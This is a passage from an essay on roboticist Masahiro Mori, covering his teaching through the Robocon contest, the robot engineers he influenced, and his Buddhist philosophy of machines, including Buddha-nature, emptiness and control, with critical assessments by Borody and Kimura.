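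Three teams are too few to show how much freedom students need, and the 1998 task was much harder than the earlier ones. But his experience suggests that getting people to think more freely is only part of teaching them to invent. Someone also has to make sure that they meet, test their work and finish it. The original class race did some of this because its rules were so simple that a team could hardly avoid finding out whether its car worked.

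Miyasaka came to think that television was spoiling the contest. He praised the 1988 task as beautifully simple, but felt that later ones rewarded spectacle over originality and made months of work depend on a match of two or three minutes. He wanted judges to mark drawings, ideas and workmanship too. He also noticed that many students came to the college because Robocon looked glamorous, and that some ran away from the work once it began. Several contestants interviewed in TJF's *Meeting People* had indeed chosen a technical college to enter Robocon.

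Some advisers have tried to keep the emphasis on learning. Shinichi Suzuki had advised the robot club at Toyohashi University of Technology for 20 years when Tainaka (2016) interviewed him. His university had won the student contest six times, more than any other, but he cared more about raising his students' competence than about winning. Despite his complaints, Miyasaka came to a view close to Mori's motto. He wrote that sharing the hardships and pleasures of building with students gave him a satisfaction in "making people" that he could find only in teaching.

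### Students and readers

Mori told Kageki that former students of his were leading the ASIMO and HRP-4C projects. The claim is at least partly right for ASIMO. Takenaka joined Honda in 1989 expecting to work on cars and was surprised to be put on a secret robot project. The Japan Patent Office's *Messages from Modern Inventors to the Next Generation* credits him with the idea for ASIMO's control method and gives his title as senior chief engineer, but does not call him the project's leader.

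Takenaka's work at Honda resembles what he learned from Mori. Honda's early walking robots were rigid, and small bumps or fast steps knocked them over. Soft soles cushioned the landing but at first left the robot unable to take a single step. After six months of trials it could cross bumps of 1 centimetre at 3 kilometres an hour. The team then studied gymnasts, skiers and people who catch themselves as they stumble. They had been trying to eliminate falling, but found that a robot was steadier if it made use of a fall than if it always resisted one. A later version walked over a 4-centimetre bump. Takenaka says that the idea for ASIMO's control came to him in the company cafeteria, which is consistent with his lecture.

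The HRP-4C claim is harder to confirm. The most likely candidate is Shuuji Kajita, a specialist in two-legged walking who co-wrote the 2009 paper on the robot. According to AIST, the national research institute that developed the robot, he earned a master's degree at Tokyo Tech in 1985, while Mori still held his chair, and a doctorate there in 1996. This makes a connection to Mori plausible, but it does not establish that Kajita was his student or led the project.

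Shigeo Hirose, one of Japan's best-known robot designers, was influenced by Mori without ever working with him. As an undergraduate in Yokohama, he found his fellow students' robots boring. He recalls in Tokyo Tech's *Shigeo Hirose* that he then read a book in which Mori described the excitement of soft, flexible machines, and wanted to build one. He told Šabanovic and Francisco (2011), in *Oral-History: Shigeo Hirose*, that the book was *Robot*, which Mori co-wrote for NHK's publishing company. He also said that he had applied to the University of Tokyo and failed to get in, so the book had more influence on his choice of subject than on his choice of university.

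Hirose entered Tokyo Tech in 1971 and joined the laboratory of Yoji Umetani, who had worked under Mori. He bought live snakes from a restaurant in Tokyo, watched them move across artificial turf, and worked out equations for their motion. His first successful snake robot ran in December 1972. When asked, Hirose said that he had not worked with Mori, and that Mori was very popular but did not do much research. Mori likewise described leaving the research to others.

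Hirose later adopted Mori's way of teaching too. He helped set up a student workshop at Tokyo Tech when his department ranked practical work below theory. The workshop became the home of a contest for robots that perform as street entertainers. He also helped survey the contest's former students about its value, in Endo, Fukushima and colleagues (2013), *Creativity Education through Street Performance Robot Contest and a Questionnaire Survey*.

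## How Buddhism shaped his writing on machines

### Two accounts of his route

There are two accounts of how Mori came to Buddhism. According to Kimura, Mori heard the complaint that engineers have no philosophy when he was an engineering student. He took it seriously, perhaps because he had studied some philosophy at higher school, and began to learn about Buddhism. In *The Metaphysical Can Opener*, Schodt reports that Mori said he became intensely interested only after founding the Jizai Institute in 1970.

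Mori told Paré and Grimaud that he had wanted to study Buddhism seriously since childhood, though many young people then rejected it, but did not get the chance until he was already building robots. The members of his institute found ordinary year-end parties dull, so one year they went to a temple to practise zazen, or seated Zen meditation. The instructor asked whether people who called themselves a "free research institute" even knew what freedom was, and told them to start by studying it as a basic idea of Buddhism.

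Both accounts can be true if the complaint gave Mori a reason to study Buddhism and the temple visit made him study it seriously. They differ on when he began, since he was a student some twenty years before the institute. He published his first books on Buddhism in 1974, which would be quick for someone who had read nothing about it before 1970, so he had probably done some reading before then.

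### A layman's practice

Mori called himself a lay Buddhist who specialised in science and technology. He was drawn mainly to Rinzai, a school of Zen that uses riddles and paradoxes to challenge fixed ways of thinking. In *The Japanese Roboticist Masahiro Mori's Buddhist Inspired Concept of "The Uncanny Valley"*, Borody (2013) describes him as a follower of both Zen and Pure Land Buddhism, which centres on devotion to the Buddha Amida. But Borody also writes that Mori did not identify with any one sect, and his evidence for Pure Land beliefs is mostly about the institute's members.

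Mori felt most deeply connected to the Heart Sutra, a very short scripture about emptiness. He chanted it while gargling in the morning, while stamping documents with his seal, and when he was about to lose his temper while driving. If the phone rang while he was chanting at home, his young daughter asked the caller to call back later.

Mori does not name the instructor who challenged the institute, but he credits a lecture by Yuian Iwasawa for his understanding of Dōgen, the thirteenth-century Zen master. Dōgen belonged to the Sōtō school, so Mori did not confine himself to Rinzai.

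Mori came to understand *jizai*, the word for freedom in his institute's name, in a Buddhist way. Its characters can mean existing through one's own awareness or simply existing naturally, and he thought the word joined these apparently contradictory senses. He believed that nobody is free in this way while a barrier remains between self and others.

### From a dog to a robot

Mori held that robots, too, have Buddha-nature. In Mahayana Buddhism, the branch that includes Zen, this is the potential for awakening. His view has precedents. *Does AI Have Buddha-Nature?*, a paper about a robot in a Kyoto temple, cites Mahayana texts according to which even insentient beings "become buddhas".

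Emptiness is the teaching that nothing exists by itself, because everything arises from conditions and relations. A car, for example, depends on its parts, its fuel, and people who know how to drive. The car exists, but it is called empty because it does not exist independently of these things.

Mori applied both ideas to machines in *The Buddha in the Robot*, which Charles S. Terry translated into English in 1981. Borody lists its source as two Japanese volumes from 1974, *Mori Masahiro no Bukkyō Nyūmon* ("Masahiro Mori's Introduction to Buddhism") and *Shingen*.

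As a child, Mori wondered why a dog has the form it does. He wrote in 1974 that he resolved the question in an instant once he began designing robots. He said he could now declare that dogs have Buddha-nature, and that robots had led him to see the Buddha.

Mori describes the insight but not the steps that led to it, though a designer's experience suggests what they could have been. Anyone who has tried to make a machine walk knows that its leg length, weight and joints constrain one another. After that experience, a dog's body looks like a solution to a design problem. To connect this with Buddha-nature, Mori also needed the idea that Buddha-nature is the law by which things take their form.

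*The Buddha in the Robot* tells of a young man who asked Mori where in the body Buddha-nature is. *Does a Robot Have Buddhanature?* (Mori, 2023), a magazine excerpt adapted from the book, gives his answer. Mori was at a loss at first, and could not remember ever putting any Buddha-nature into a robot. He then turned to Iwasawa's lecture on Dōgen, which describes Buddha-nature as the principle that moves everything and fills every hair, the earth and the sea, rather than as an organ like the heart or liver.

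If that is right, robots have Buddha-nature because everything does. Mori asserts this on the authority of Buddhist teaching, but he argues for a change in how people see things, starting with their habit of valuing only what is convenient to them. Carrion disgusts us but feeds vultures. When a typhoon ended a drought at Lake Okutama, Tokyo's main source of water, people were relieved until the same water overflowed the lake and swept away houses downstream.

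Mori's most original argument is that to control something is also to be controlled by it. While driving to work, he wondered why he was so sure that he was driving the car and not the other way round. To make the car turn, he had to move his hands and feet as its controls required. He thought more automation would not change this, because even a door that opened at a thought would require someone to think the right thought.

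Mori argued that a thermostat, the heating and the air in the room work as one unit. The thermostat switches the heating on and off. This changes the air temperature, which in turn controls the thermostat. He argued that people see a controller and a controlled thing because they have separate words for them.

This is a correct account of feedback, since each part of the loop affects the others. But a person sets the desired temperature. Likewise, the driver chooses where to go, and the car determines the driver's movements only because the driver wants to get there.

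Mori anticipated the objection that people have wills and machines do not. He said he could build a robot that looked for a socket whenever its batteries ran low. It would seem to act of its own free will, although he had given it that appetite. He thought the Buddha, or emptiness, had likewise created people and given them their wills. He concluded that whatever people make must also come from emptiness and share in Buddha-nature, so when someone operates a machine, Buddha-nature is operating Buddha-nature.

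The last steps of the argument depend on the premise that emptiness creates people and their wills. They also give robots no special standing, since the self-charging robot has no more Buddha-nature than a hammer. Mori used "Buddha-nature" in two senses. Borody quotes a passage in the book in which robots have "the potential for attaining buddhahood". In the argument from Dōgen, however, Buddha-nature is a law that runs through all things, and a robot can be subject to that law without being able to awaken.

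Kimura suggests that Mori gradually extended the idea of Buddha-nature from dogs to robots, and quotes him as saying, about thirty years after 1974, that robots have it as a matter of course. But Mori had said so by 1981, when the English translation appeared.

### Power, desire and the 1987 message

Mori thought machines could do harm despite their Buddha-nature. In the 1974 book he wrote that machines had become powerful companions that people could no longer live without. People therefore had to become spiritually mature enough to control human power multiplied by machine power. He considered this a job for religion, by which he meant Buddhism.

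If machines multiply a person's power rather than just adding a fixed amount to it, the same carelessness does more harm with every improvement in the machine.

Mori saw desire as the main danger. Borody describes a graph in the book on which Mori compared human desire with a natural balance, in which desire stops once it is satisfied. Mori wrote that human desires behave more like a bomb, because each one ignites others around it. A control engineer would call this positive feedback, in which a system's response to a disturbance makes the disturbance larger.

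Mori also used the idea of emptiness more optimistically. In 1987, as the new chairman of the Robotics Society of Japan, he wrote to its members about the Heart Sutra's best-known line, "form is indeed emptiness; emptiness is indeed form". He continued, in Schodt's translation, "A robot has form … but it is also infinite." He meant that there is no limit to the shapes robots can take, the work they can do or the ways people can use them. He thought that with better insight, engineers could create endless interesting and useful robots and find more spiritual enjoyment in the work.

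If a thing has no fixed essence, nothing about it restricts it to its usual purpose, which is also the lesson of Mori's trick with the marker pen. Strictly speaking, though, the lack of a fixed essence does not make anything infinite.

### The later books

Mori's early books explain Buddhism through everyday events, and most of the later ones focus on the teachings themselves. Kimura noticed that Mori hardly mentions robots when he interprets scriptures. The connection between Buddhism and machines is clearest where he writes about building and using them.

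The title of *Learn to Step Back* (2011), Mori's work on technology and society, echoes Dōgen's instruction to learn the backward step, which turns attention inward. Mori argued that Japan had reached a dead end by valuing only progress, and that technology had become too closely tied to greed. By stepping back he meant re-examining one's own mind and then returning to the world with a different kind of technology. One of his examples was a boat with no engine that uses the river's current to move forward. The advice extends his remark in the uncanny valley essay about pulling back.

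*New Theory of Buddhism* (2013) is Mori's most systematic attempt to describe emptiness. He avoided the usual Japanese word for understanding, *rikai*, because its second character means "taking apart". He replaced that character with one that sounds the same but means "meeting", because he thought a person has to encounter these teachings and cannot just analyse them.

Mori compared emptiness to electricity. Household appliances look very different, but they all depend on a few effects of electricity, such as heating, magnetism and chemical change. If the universe contained only electricity, he wrote, it would correspond to *saṃskāra*, the formative force through which emptiness works. He summed up the workings of this force as living, making and controlling. Each thing it forms is provisional and vanishes when the conditions that produced it change.

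The comparison is vivid, but it makes emptiness look like a substance hidden behind things. Many Buddhist philosophers deny this and hold that emptiness is only the absence of independent existence. Mori's account of emptiness is closer to the *Awakening of Faith*, a scripture he also explained, which treats one mind as the ground of everything. Because Kimura had never built an electrical appliance, he could follow the comparison intellectually but not feel its force.

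Mori returned to machines in 2014 with *Robotto kōgaku to ningen*, a book on robots and people. Kimura thinks Mori wrote it for roboticists. *Kōgaku* normally means engineering, but Mori wrote its first syllable with the character for "think". In the book he dismissed the comfort people get from pet robots, saying it develops the inner life only at a low level. Kimura found this a surprising opinion for a roboticist.

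### Two-in-one

Mori considered the essence of Buddhism to be two-in-one, the principle that opposites should be joined in a unity that underlies both. Marui (2022) explains in *The Idea of Fusing Duality into Unity* how Mori presented this principle in an NHK television interview broadcast on 30 June 2019.

His first example was a car's accelerator and brake, which have opposite effects but serve the single purpose of driving. A car would crash without a brake and never leave the garage without an accelerator, so the designer and the driver have to make the two work together.

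Mori then applied the principle to good and bad, tracing both to a common ground that is neither. He held that a person can turn something bad into something good by first returning it to that ground, which requires control of one's own mind. Any technology can serve good or bad ends, so engineers need this self-control as well as technical skill.

The two examples work differently. A driver needs both acceleration and braking in the right amounts, but nobody needs any amount of evil. Mori proposed converting bad into good, as with the marker pen. This is good advice for a person who wants to do right, but it helps less against people who don't, and a landmine is harder to convert than a marker. Brakes and speed limits protect people even from drivers with no self-control, while Mori's ethics depends largely on the character of the person in charge.

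### An enlightened machine

In the 2014 book, Mori wrote that a robot is already enlightened just as it is, and that giving it self-awareness would be needless meddling. This was the claim that most puzzled Kimura. Mori argued that the line between self and other is vague even in ordinary life, and that Buddhism denies the existence of a fixed self. On this view, people are deluded because they believe in such a self. A robot has no such belief, so an engineer who gave it self-awareness would introduce the problem that Buddhist practice is supposed to cure.

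Kimura wondered how a machine that had never practised could be awakened. One could answer from Mori's texts that practice is a remedy for delusion, and a robot has no delusions to remedy. But by that reasoning a stone is enlightened too, and never having had a delusion is different from overcoming one. Buddhists also expect an awakened being to have wisdom and compassion, which do not follow from a lack of delusion.

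Mori thought machines deserve little credit for behaving well. When Paré asked him whether robots that serve people should be more polite than humans, Mori laughed and said it was only a matter of programming, because a robot cannot disobey its program.

His claim that robots are enlightened also conflicts with his views about minds. He told Kageki that no one can explain whether an object can have a mind, and he did not know whether a computer might one day be in a bad mood or dislike someone. He thought people would never solve the problem. This is consistent with finding Buddha-nature in robots, since he also found it in rocks. But nobody can be sure that a robot is free of delusions without knowing whether it has a mind.

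Kimura was also puzzled by Mori's description of animals as "machines without gaps", which seems to reduce living things to mechanisms. "Gaps" presumably refers to the empty spaces between a machine's parts, which an animal's body lacks because it is made of working tissue throughout. Kimura found an answer in Mori's account of emptiness. In that account, natural and artificial things consist of the same elements and differ in how complex their organisation is, so it is a mistake to divide the living sharply from the non-living. On this reading, Mori was not demoting animals by calling them machines, because he did not consider machines inferior.

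In a 2011 newspaper interview quoted by Borody, Mori went further, saying that robots, plants and stones all have a spirit, that a squeaking hinge is asking for oil, and that he thanked his chopsticks and they answered. Kimura's 2016 conference paper, *Machine Connecting a Human to a Human*, distinguishes Mori's position from the animist or Shinto ideas that Western writers often find in Japanese robotics, although his remarks sound like animism, the belief that spirits inhabit objects. Mori may have been speaking figuratively. A squeak does indicate that a hinge needs oil, and in *The Buddha in the Robot* he similarly treated accidents and pollution as warnings that people had neglected the Buddha-nature in their machines.

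### Losing the self in making

Mori believed that people could experience the loss of self without studying Buddhism. He told Paré and Grimaud that a photographer forgets the self and becomes the scene in the viewfinder, and that the same thing happens to anyone absorbed in making something. He considered zazen the most effective way to reach this state, but his favourite example was Robocon, where school and college students concentrate so hard on their robots that the "I" disappears and only the robot remains. He called this *monozukuri zanmai*, or complete absorption in making things.

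He also identified Robocon with the logic of the Diamond Sutra, which follows a pattern like "A is not A, and therefore we call it A". For the contest, this could mean that students become real makers once they stop being selves separate from the machine. Mori concluded that the robot acts as a bodhisattva, a being who leads others to awakening, and took this as another reason to find Buddha-nature in it.

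Mori's account of absorption in hard work is plausible, since the experience is familiar. He interprets this absorption as an experience of the Diamond Sutra, though Kimura points out that the students know nothing about the sutra.

Kimura's last doubt was whether Buddhism could guide technology in a country where most people encounter it only at funerals. Mori could reply that students do not need to know the scriptures if building a robot teaches them the essential thing. Kimura adds that scientists and engineers may find Mori's explanations easier to follow than traditional ones. But in 2016 he was still unsure whether roboticists or the public would accept them.

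Robocon may teach students to forget themselves, but Mori also wanted Buddhism to teach people to control their power. Being absorbed in a project doesn't necessarily teach that control, since someone can be just as absorbed in building a weapon.

### How Borody and Kimura judge him

Borody reads all of Mori's work, including the uncanny valley essay, as an appeal for compassion. On this view, Mori wanted robots to embody compassion and not provoke aversion, and people owe robots the compassion they owe all living things. Borody's evidence includes the essay's example of a wooden hand made by a carver of Buddhist statues.

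This fits Mori's 2005 letter, which put Buddhist statues at the top of the curve, better than it fits the essay. Mori dated his serious study of Buddhism to about the time he wrote the essay or later, and he told Paré and Grimaud that the link between the carved hand and his research on fingers was pure coincidence. He also told them about a priest who chopped up a statue of the Buddha and burned it to warm a freezing traveller. When Paré suggested that people could likewise take a robot apart if they had to, Mori laughed and agreed.

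Borody also criticizes Mori as naive for calling Buddhism the truest and most perfect of religions. This is fair, since *The Buddha in the Robot* offers little comparison with any other religion. He also objects that Mori's emphasis on the oneness of all things neglects the dignity of individuals. Mori had a partial answer, since he accepted that things differ and denied only that they exist separately. He wrote that land is land because the ocean is the ocean. But this does not explain why an individual person should matter more than an individual robot.

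Borody's description of Mori as a "transhumanist" is less convincing. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, whereas Mori wanted people to limit their desires and had no interest in building a robot exactly like a person.

Kimura calls Mori a rare thinker and doubts that he is typical of Japanese roboticists. The roboticists Kimura has met use philosophy, for instance to work out what recognition or consciousness is before trying to build it, but they seldom connect their machines with how they themselves should live. Kimura admits that he knows only a few, but his impression is still a reason for caution about using Mori as evidence that Japanese religion explains Japanese robots.
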